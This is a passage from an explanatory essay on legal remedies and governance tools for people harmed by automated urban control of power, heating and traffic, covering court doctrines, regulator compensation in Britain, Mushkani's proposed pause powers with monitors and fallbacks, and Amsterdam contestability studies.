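A claim for money avoids this problem. By the time *Craft* reached the Supreme Court, the dispute over the double meters had ended and the couple no longer wanted a hearing from the utility, but the case could continue because they were also claiming damages. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Court decided that a claim for even a token sum, such as one dollar, can allow a case about a completed violation of someone's rights to continue.

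American courts also make an exception for harms that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The harm must be too brief for a court to rule on before it ends, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same person will suffer it again. A four-hour power cut meets the first condition.

Recurrence is harder to show. Suppose a utility sheds load twice a year and picks 10 of its 200 feeders at random each time. A customer has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each event and a 40 per cent chance of losing it at least once in five years. A judge might find that too speculative. If an AI instead always picks the feeders with the lowest harm scores, and hers is near the bottom of the list, she could expect to be disconnected nearly every time, which would help her case.

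Retraining the AI after the decision shouldn't be enough for the utility to end the challenge. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court decided that a defendant who voluntarily stops wrongful conduct has to make it absolutely clear that the conduct won't start again. A utility that retrains its model every night would find this hard to show for any particular version.

Perez also mentions an Australian court that set aside a debt in 2019, after the government had stopped using the calculation behind it. The "robodebt" system used averaged incomes and a fixed formula, not a learned model. The ruling still helped the person concerned, because the alleged debt still stood.

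Court orders that stop AI systems are rare. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept in his study, courts stopped the system in 41. They relied on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, in 28 of those cases and on private law, such as contract or negligence, in the other 13.

### Proving who caused the loss

To win damages, the pharmacist usually has to show that a wrongful act more likely than not caused her loss. In the earlier example, repeated runs of the AI suggested that the faulty meter caused at least 78 per cent of the disconnections. If the court accepts the reruns as evidence, that is more than the one half needed to show causation.

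She also has to show that the disconnection spoiled the insulin, which gives the utility another point to dispute. Suppose the utility shows that her fridge had been failing for weeks, so the chance that the power cut spoiled the insulin is only 60 per cent. If the two questions are independent, the chance that the meter caused her loss is 0.78 × 0.60, or about 47 per cent. Courts don't always multiply probabilities this way, and a judge who considered each question separately could find for her on both.

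A legal challenge may fail even when causation is clear. During New York's 1977 blackout, an apartment building's water pump stopped. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs. A jury in another case had found that the utility, Consolidated Edison, caused the blackout through gross negligence.

New York's highest court decided in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that a tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during a blackout couldn't sue the electric utility. He was a customer for the electricity in his flat, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The court feared that allowing such lawsuits would expose the utility to unlimited claims from millions of people. No AI was involved, but the same reasoning would prevent many people from suing over an AI's decisions in shared buildings, including visitors and tenants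 whose landlord pays for the heating.

Customers with a direct contract may face another limit, because many American utilities have regulator-approved service terms that make them liable for gross negligence but not for ordinary mistakes. Failing to notice one faulty meter sounds like an ordinary mistake. Ignoring repeated warnings that the AI was misreading it might be more serious, so one customer's written report of a problem may help later customers sue.

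### An operator that nobody can sue for damages

Some operators can avoid paying even when they are clearly at fault. *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023) arose from the winter storm of February 2021, when ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered severe power cuts to prevent the grid from collapsing completely. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sued ERCOT over prices and payments during the storm. The court considered the case together with one in which an investor in power stations accused ERCOT of publishing misleading forecasts. Neither case was about a learned AI system.

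ERCOT is a private non-profit company, but the Texas Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that it has *sovereign immunity*, the government's protection from being sued without its consent. The majority emphasised that state law gives ERCOT its public role and puts it under the control of the Public Utility Commission. It also decided that the claims had to be brought to the commission. The dissenting judges objected to giving a private company this immunity.

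The majority has a serious argument. A grid operator that feared thousands of lawsuits might hesitate to disconnect customers when a few minutes' delay could bring down the grid, and customers would pay any damages through their bills. But immunity removes a reason to check the AI's list of medical customers beforehand. Operators would have less reason to hesitate if they were liable for careless preparation but not for the decision to shed load.

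In the cold-storage case, the Supreme Court let Chicago act first partly because the owner could sue later. Immunity also weakens that justification, because the pharmacist could be denied both a hearing before an emergency disconnection and damages afterwards. She might still have a claim against the local utility or the AI's vendor, which don't automatically share ERCOT's immunity, and she could complain to the commission.

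City traffic authorities often have partial immunity from lawsuits. In Texas, a city is generally not liable for a malfunctioning signal unless it fails to fix the fault within a reasonable time after someone reports it. This rule works fairly well for a broken lamp, but if an AI changes the signal timing every few minutes, the city could argue that each bad timing was a new decision or that it ended before anyone could report it. A pedestrian would do better to report the recurring pattern than a single instance of bad timing.

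### Britain's forced prepayment meters

Affected people can sometimes get compensation through a regulator instead of the courts. In Britain, a regulator obtained compensation for tens of thousands of energy customers whose suppliers had moved them to prepayment meters without their consent. The reported cases did not involve a learned AI system, but many of the meters allowed remote control.

A prepayment meter automatically cuts off a customer's energy supply when their credit runs out. The supplier has decided this in advance, so it doesn't have to order each disconnection. Citizens Advice, a charity, estimated that 3.2 million people ran out of credit in 2022 because they couldn't afford to top up.

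The supplier needed a court warrant to enter a home and replace an older meter. It can switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely, so there is no installer in the home who might see medical equipment or a baby and stop the switch.

In February 2023, *The Times* reported that agents working for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit prepayment meters. Suppliers paused forced installations, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, reviewed their conduct from January 2022 to January 2023. In May 2025, Ofgem announced a package from eight other suppliers for about 40,000 customers, and it dealt with British Gas separately.

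| Part of the package | Total | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | £5.6 million | £140 |
| Debt written off | £13 million | £325 |
| Total | £18.6 million | £465 |

The averages are simple divisions and hide large differences, since a customer without debt gained nothing from the write-off. Still, £140 is a small sum for somebody who spent part of a winter without heating, and the announcement came at least 28 months after the forced installations it covered, too late for the money to restore heating that winter.

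The scheme did solve several problems that would have stopped most of these customers from winning in court. They didn't each have to hire a lawyer or prove how a supplier's internal decisions had affected them, and the matter didn't end when their supply was restored. Ofgem could examine thousands of similar decisions together, which is also a sensible way to deal with an AI that has repeated one mistake across a city.

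Ofgem also changed the procedure for future customers. Suppliers must now try to contact a customer at least ten times and make a welfare visit before a forced switch. They must add £30 of credit, and they can't switch households that need a continuous supply for health reasons. The same rules cover remote switching, which a supplier's software can do in seconds.

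## Giving residents a power to pause automated control

A power to pause an automated system could help residents sooner than compensation from a regulator. Existing law mostly reserves that power for operators and public authorities.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a wider arrangement for buildings, power grids and traffic signals. It sets out who may pause a system, on what evidence and for how long, and what runs during the pause. So far Mushkani has tested the arrangement only in simulations.

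### Three levels of pause

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate danger to safety or equipment | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | An official chosen by the city | Fairness, accessibility or service quality has crossed a set limit | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

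An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. A board hold requires a public notice and a plan for reducing the harm.

Any resident may file a request, but only the official or the board can grant a longer pause, so residents can't override anything under the proposal, despite its name. The proposal limits how long each pause may last but sets no deadline for answering a request. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends reviewing contested AI decisions within a defined time and keeping a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. A city that adopted Mushkani's policy would do well to add both, because otherwise it could leave requests unanswered.

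The policy covers systems that a city runs or contracts out. It probably would not have covered Xcel's locked thermostats, because a private utility ran that programme.

### Measuring who bears the harm

Four kinds of monitor can trigger a pause. One predicts the rate of dangerous events, with a suggested limit of one in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Another counts the minutes per day that a group loses accessibility, with a limit of 30. A third compares the quality of the service with a standard that varies by service.

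The fourth is the *disparity ratio*, which compares how much two groups lose relative to their needs:

D = (E[*h*(*g*)] / E[*b*(*g*)]) ÷ (E[*h*(ḡ)] / E[*b*(ḡ)])

Here *g* is a group that the city has chosen to protect and ḡ is everyone else. The harm *h* might be the electricity a customer went without, *b* is a baseline such as the customer's normal demand, and E means the average. If protected customers lose 30 per cent of their electricity and everyone else loses 20 per cent, D is 1.5, which is above the suggested limit of 1.2 and would trigger a pause.

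A ratio doesn't show how large the harm is. Losses of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent give a ratio of 2 and trigger an unnecessary pause, while no pause occurs at losses of 90 and 80 per cent, because the ratio is only 1.125, even though both groups are badly harmed. A city would therefore also need a threshold for absolute loss. Mushkani's load-shedding design partly provides one, because it also triggers when the supply to protected customers approaches a minimum.

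Mushkani consulted municipal staff and leaders of organisations for older adults, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing. They helped choose the monitors but didn't endorse any of the numbers, so the threshold of 1.2 is only a placeholder. In *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, Mushkani (2025) suggests that residents set such thresholds through several months of open online discussion.

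### From a crossed limit to a fallback

The software that enforces the limits works as follows:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The software calculates the monitors.
3. If all of them are within their limits, the command goes ahead.
4. If one isn't, the software picks a level of pause, records the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to a fallback.
5. A timer starts, and a review begins.

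This resembles the Simplex architecture, with limits on unfairness added to the physical ones. As in that design, engineers have to test each fallback beforehand:

- **Power:** Customers take turns losing power, with a cap on the disparity between groups and exemptions for clinics and lifts. A fixed procedure replaces machine learning in dispatch.
- **Buildings:** Occupied rooms stay between 20 and 24 °C with adequate ventilation, and the heating doesn't drop for the night while protected groups are inside.
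- **Traffic:** Signals follow a fixed plan with a walk phase in every cycle and no pedestrian red longer than 60 seconds. Buses get priority on chosen routes.

The policy requires an official or a board to approve the longer pauses, but the software switches to the fallback as soon as a monitor crosses its limit. The simulations therefore test limits and fallbacks, but they don't model a board's deliberation and vote.

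### Shifting the burden of a power shortage

The load-shedding simulation covers one day in 15-minute steps. A shortage forces a utility to cut 76.51 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the override changes only how that cut is divided among customers. The last column below isn't in Mushkani's paper. It shows an equal percentage cut for all customers, calculated from the reported figures, which imply that general customers needed about three times as much electricity as protected ones.

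| | Original controller | With the override | Equal percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh | 19.0 MWh |
| General customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh | 57.5 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

General customers lose more than twice as much as before, and about 5 MWh more than they would under an equal cut. If the city had chosen them as the group to watch, the ratio would be 1/0.69, or 1.45. That is above the limit of 1.2, so the fallback would itself trigger a pause.

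Favouring the protected group is defensible because its members have medical or accessibility needs, and an hour without power can harm them far more. But calling this "reducing disparity" is misleading, because it deliberately favours one group. A city could limit the ratio in both directions, to between 0.83 and 1.2, and list exemptions such as clinics separately. Everyone else could then see how much extra they were giving up and for whom.

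The improvement from 5.61 is also weak evidence about real utilities. Mushkani gave the original controller a cost formula that put the protected group at a disadvantage, so the simulation shows that the fallback can correct a built-in unfairness. And a real utility usually can't spare protected customers who share a feeder with everyone else.

### A late evening and a long red light

In the heating simulation, older people use a community centre until 22:00, but the schedule lets the building cool from 20:00. Staff use the override to report that people are still there. This removes two hours of discomfort and uses 77 more kilowatt-hours on a cold day, an increase of 1.1 per cent.

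That is a good trade, but a caretaker could get the same result by correcting the closing time in the schedule. The override is more useful for a one-off event that isn't in the schedule. Either way, the people in the cold room depend on staff to act.

The traffic simulation has 16 junctions in a grid. The override takes effect when the median pedestrian wait near places such as care homes passes 60 seconds, or when buses become too irregular.

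| | Original controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The change saves each pedestrian 48 seconds on average and delays each vehicle by 6. If every vehicle carries one person, it saves time overall as long as there are fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. On a main road with few pedestrians, it would increase total travel time, though a city might still want it outside a care home.

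Mushkani reports a median pedestrian wait of 55.9 seconds, which is hard to explain. If the red light for pedestrians lasts at most 60 seconds and people arrive at random, half of those who have to wait should wait no more than 30 seconds. Mushkani gives no reason for the longer waits. Perhaps people crossed more than one road, or the fallback wasn't running all the time. A walk phase in every cycle should shorten waits, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

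All three simulations are deterministic and use synthetic data, so they don't show how the results would vary with the weather or the traffic. The paper mentions tests of other thresholds but doesn't report their results. It is unclear whether any of the simulated controllers had learned from data. The power controller minimises a cost, the heating follows a schedule, and the traffic controller is "inspired by" both programmed and learned methods.

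### A gap in the fairness guarantee

Mushkani also offers a proof that the fallback limits disparity. According to the proof, if the ratio stays at or below 1.2 at every step, it also stays at or below 1.2 over the whole period. Mushkani notes that the proof applies only while the fallback is running, so it doesn't cover harm before the switch.

The conclusion can fail even within that time. For example, if the fallback cuts both groups by 40 per cent in one hour and by 5 per cent in the next, the ratio is 1 in each hour.

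| | Protected: needed | Protected: lost | General: needed | General: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 30 MWh | 12 MWh | 60 MWh | 24 MWh |
| Second hour | 10 MWh | 0.5 MWh | 60 MWh | 3 MWh |
| Both hours | 40 MWh | 12.5 MWh (31%) | 120 MWh | 27 MWh (22.5%) |

Over both hours the ratio is 1.39, which breaks the limit, because the protected group needed most of its electricity in the hour with the deep cut. The proof works only if the two groups' demand rises and falls together, and people who are at home all day may well have a different pattern from everyone else. To fix this, the fallback should keep a running total of each group's losses and apply the limit to that total.

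### What a civic board can stop in time

For most single events, only the engineer or an automatic device can act in time. A board can't meet before a four-hour power cut ends, let alone before a relay opens, and even the municipal pause depends on an official who is awake and has seen the figures.

The board would therefore mostly pause policies rather than individual actions. Before the next power shortage, for example, it could pause the formula that ranks feeders. It could also pause a signal plan that makes people outside a care home wait 90 seconds in every cycle. That harm recurs all day, so a pause helps even if the board takes two weeks to agree on it. The pause order should describe the behaviour it forbids. If it named only a version of the software, a company that retrains its model every night could comply by installing the next version.

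In a later paper, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) proposes standing groups of residents called deliberative cells. They would oversee software that scores streets or produces images for planning, both advisory uses. Unlike the civic board, a cell could recommend a pause but couldn't impose one.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), the dissertation that develops the idea, suggests 12 to 18 members who meet every three months, with extra sessions when complaints cluster. Quarterly meetings are frequent enough for a map that a city consults once a year to plan repairs, but a harmful traffic signal plan could run for nearly three months unless somebody called an extra session.

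No city has yet taken the framework through a full cycle of buying, using, contesting and retiring a system. Mushkani lists whether anyone uses pause powers as a question for future research. The record so far isn't encouraging, since Perez found many incidents in which nobody used an existing way to stop the AI.

### The cardboard charge point

Kars Alfrink and other researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied whether residents want the power to pause automated control, and whether they would use it, by showing people designs for public AI systems. Simulations can't show either of these things.

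In *Tensions in transparent urban AI* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues describe their part in a project to explain "smart" charging to drivers of electric cars in Amsterdam. At the time, 452 of the city's charging stations charged cars faster when solar power was plentiful and more slowly when the grid was busy. The team built a full-size cardboard charge point with a tablet on top. The tablet listed the rules that set the charging speed, including one that gave shared cars priority.

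Nine drivers tried the prototype at a fast-charging site. A researcher changed its screens with a hidden remote control, so no AI was running. Alfrink and colleagues also analysed the project's documents and found that its organisers hoped honest explanations would let drivers judge whether the system was fair, and that drivers would then accept it.

Most of the drivers were indifferent to the automation and found the explanations a burden. They objected mainly to the priority for shared cars, which none of them drove. Several mistook the listed rules for buttons and tried to choose among them. One driver, on learning there was nothing to choose, asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?"

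Drivers who disliked a decision mostly said they would look for another charge point, and hardly any thought of trying to change the rules. But tenants can't easily switch to another heating system, and nobody can switch to a different grid in a power shortage. The study gives some support to Mushkani's approach, because it suggests that an explanation is of little use without a way to act on it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) similarly treats the ability to question a system and intervene as part of what makes transparency meaningful.

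The study had only nine participants, who were better educated than average. All of them were customers using the equipment, so the study included nobody who was affected without using it, such as a neighbour who had lost a parking space to the charge point.

### Amsterdam's camera cars

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) looks at the same problem from the city's side. Amsterdam already uses cars with cameras to check parking. Software reads the number plates, and if a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, a person examines four photographs before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the pictures.

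This is a good appeal process, and it works partly because a fine is easy to undo. The same website would help someone much less if their flat had overheated.

The researchers made a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street. Residents in the video contest its mistakes in four steps: they get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and receive a decision. The city then improves the system. The video drew on an earlier framework. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists the framework's five features as built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, intervention requests and tools for scrutiny.

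Alfrink and colleagues showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, interviewed them, and identified 13 obstacles in their answers. Some were about money and staff. One official compared the likely workload to that of freedom-of-information requests, where the city was two years behind. Contracts were another obstacle, since they typically ran for three years and the city couldn't add conditions until the next one. A civic board that found a fault in a vendor's controller could face the same problem, unless the contract already gave the city a right to pause the controller.

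Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to develop a model with five routes for contestation. Residents can appeal against a decision, help develop the system, or help make the policy behind it. The other two routes report patterns across all appeals to the developers and to the policy-makers. Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam focused on individual appeals and participation in development. One official said that if ten people complain about the same thing, somebody should check whether the system is at fault.

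A civic board could help most by carrying that pattern back, because it would see many complaints together and could act on the policy. However, the interviews show what officials expected to go wrong, and no residents took part. In a follow-up study, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) ran five workshops in which 18 practitioners used a diagram of these routes to produce ten concept designs. The three studies have tested a cardboard model, a video and a diagram, but none has tested a power to stop equipment that is in use.

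### Would people misuse it?

Residents may use a power to pause strategically. Some drivers at the charge point said they would time their charging to get a faster or cheaper session, which does little harm and may even help the grid. Strategic use is more harmful in load shedding, because the total cut is fixed and each megawatt-hour that one group keeps comes from another. A well-organised district could ask for a pause whenever its turn to lose power was approaching.

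Mushkani's main protection is to require every override to cite a monitor that has crossed its published limit, so a district could not use one merely because it dislikes its turn. For the later deliberative cells, Mushkani adds limited terms, rotation and rules on conflicts of interest. These protections are reasonable, but groups would instead compete earlier, over who counts as protected and where the limit lies. Before adopting a limit, the city should publish the burden that each proposed limit would place on everyone else.

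A poor measure of success could also distort the system. The paper on legal reasonableness suggests counting successful citizen overrides, among other measures. A high count could mean that the city listens to residents or that its controllers work badly, and a city could raise its score by approving unnecessary pauses.

A more serious worry among engineers is that untrained people could make a live system dangerous. The proposal addresses much of this worry because a pause only switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested, and board members cannot open a breaker or turn off a signal.

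The remaining danger is that conditions may change during a long hold. A fixed signal plan that was safe for a weekend may be unsafe three weeks later, when roadworks have closed a lane. The proposal lets an engineer switch off AI control at once, but it doesn't specify who may end a board's hold early if the fixed plan becomes more dangerous than the AI. An engineer should be able to end the hold, provided that the board gets the reasons the same day. Without that requirement, the operator could cancel any hold it disliked.

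### Who would sit on the board?

A board of residents may not understand the system it is judging. Several Amsterdam officials raised this concern about existing review bodies, and one felt that a council advising on a benefits algorithm hadn't understood its design. But the officials' own colleagues also made mistakes. They had been describing a score of 0.8 as 80 per cent accuracy, when the score actually measures how closely the software's outline of an object overlaps the real one.

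The better reply is to divide the work between engineers and residents. Engineers can judge whether a fallback is safe, but they have no special knowledge of whether 90 seconds is too long for an older person to stand at a crossing. Residents also have information the controller lacks, such as when the community centre really closes. Mushkani proposes having municipal staff advise the cells without voting and bringing in independent facilitators.

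Unequal participation is harder to solve. The officials described "reporting inequality", in which richer districts report rubbish more often and get better service as a result. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people who use an equally bad crossing. If 5 per cent complain in the first and 1 per cent in the second, the city receives 50 complaints from one and 10 from the other. If the city opens a review only after 20 complaints, only the first district gets one. Some officials therefore opposed tying changes directly to individual reports.

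Monitors can correct part of this, because they measure the wait at both crossings whether or not anybody complains. But they cover only what somebody chose to measure, so a city still needs to hear from residents. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people should be able to contest decisions collectively, to guard against erroneous, exclusionary and arbitrary ones. A tenants' association or charity could bring a case for people who would not file one themselves.

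Mushkani would choose most members of a cell by sampling across demographic groups and offer them pay, childcare and translation. This would cost more than using volunteers, and members could still tire of the work or drop out. Mushkani also asks cities to record whose experience is missing from the cell. For a board that can pause a heating system, that record should include people who were too ill to attend.
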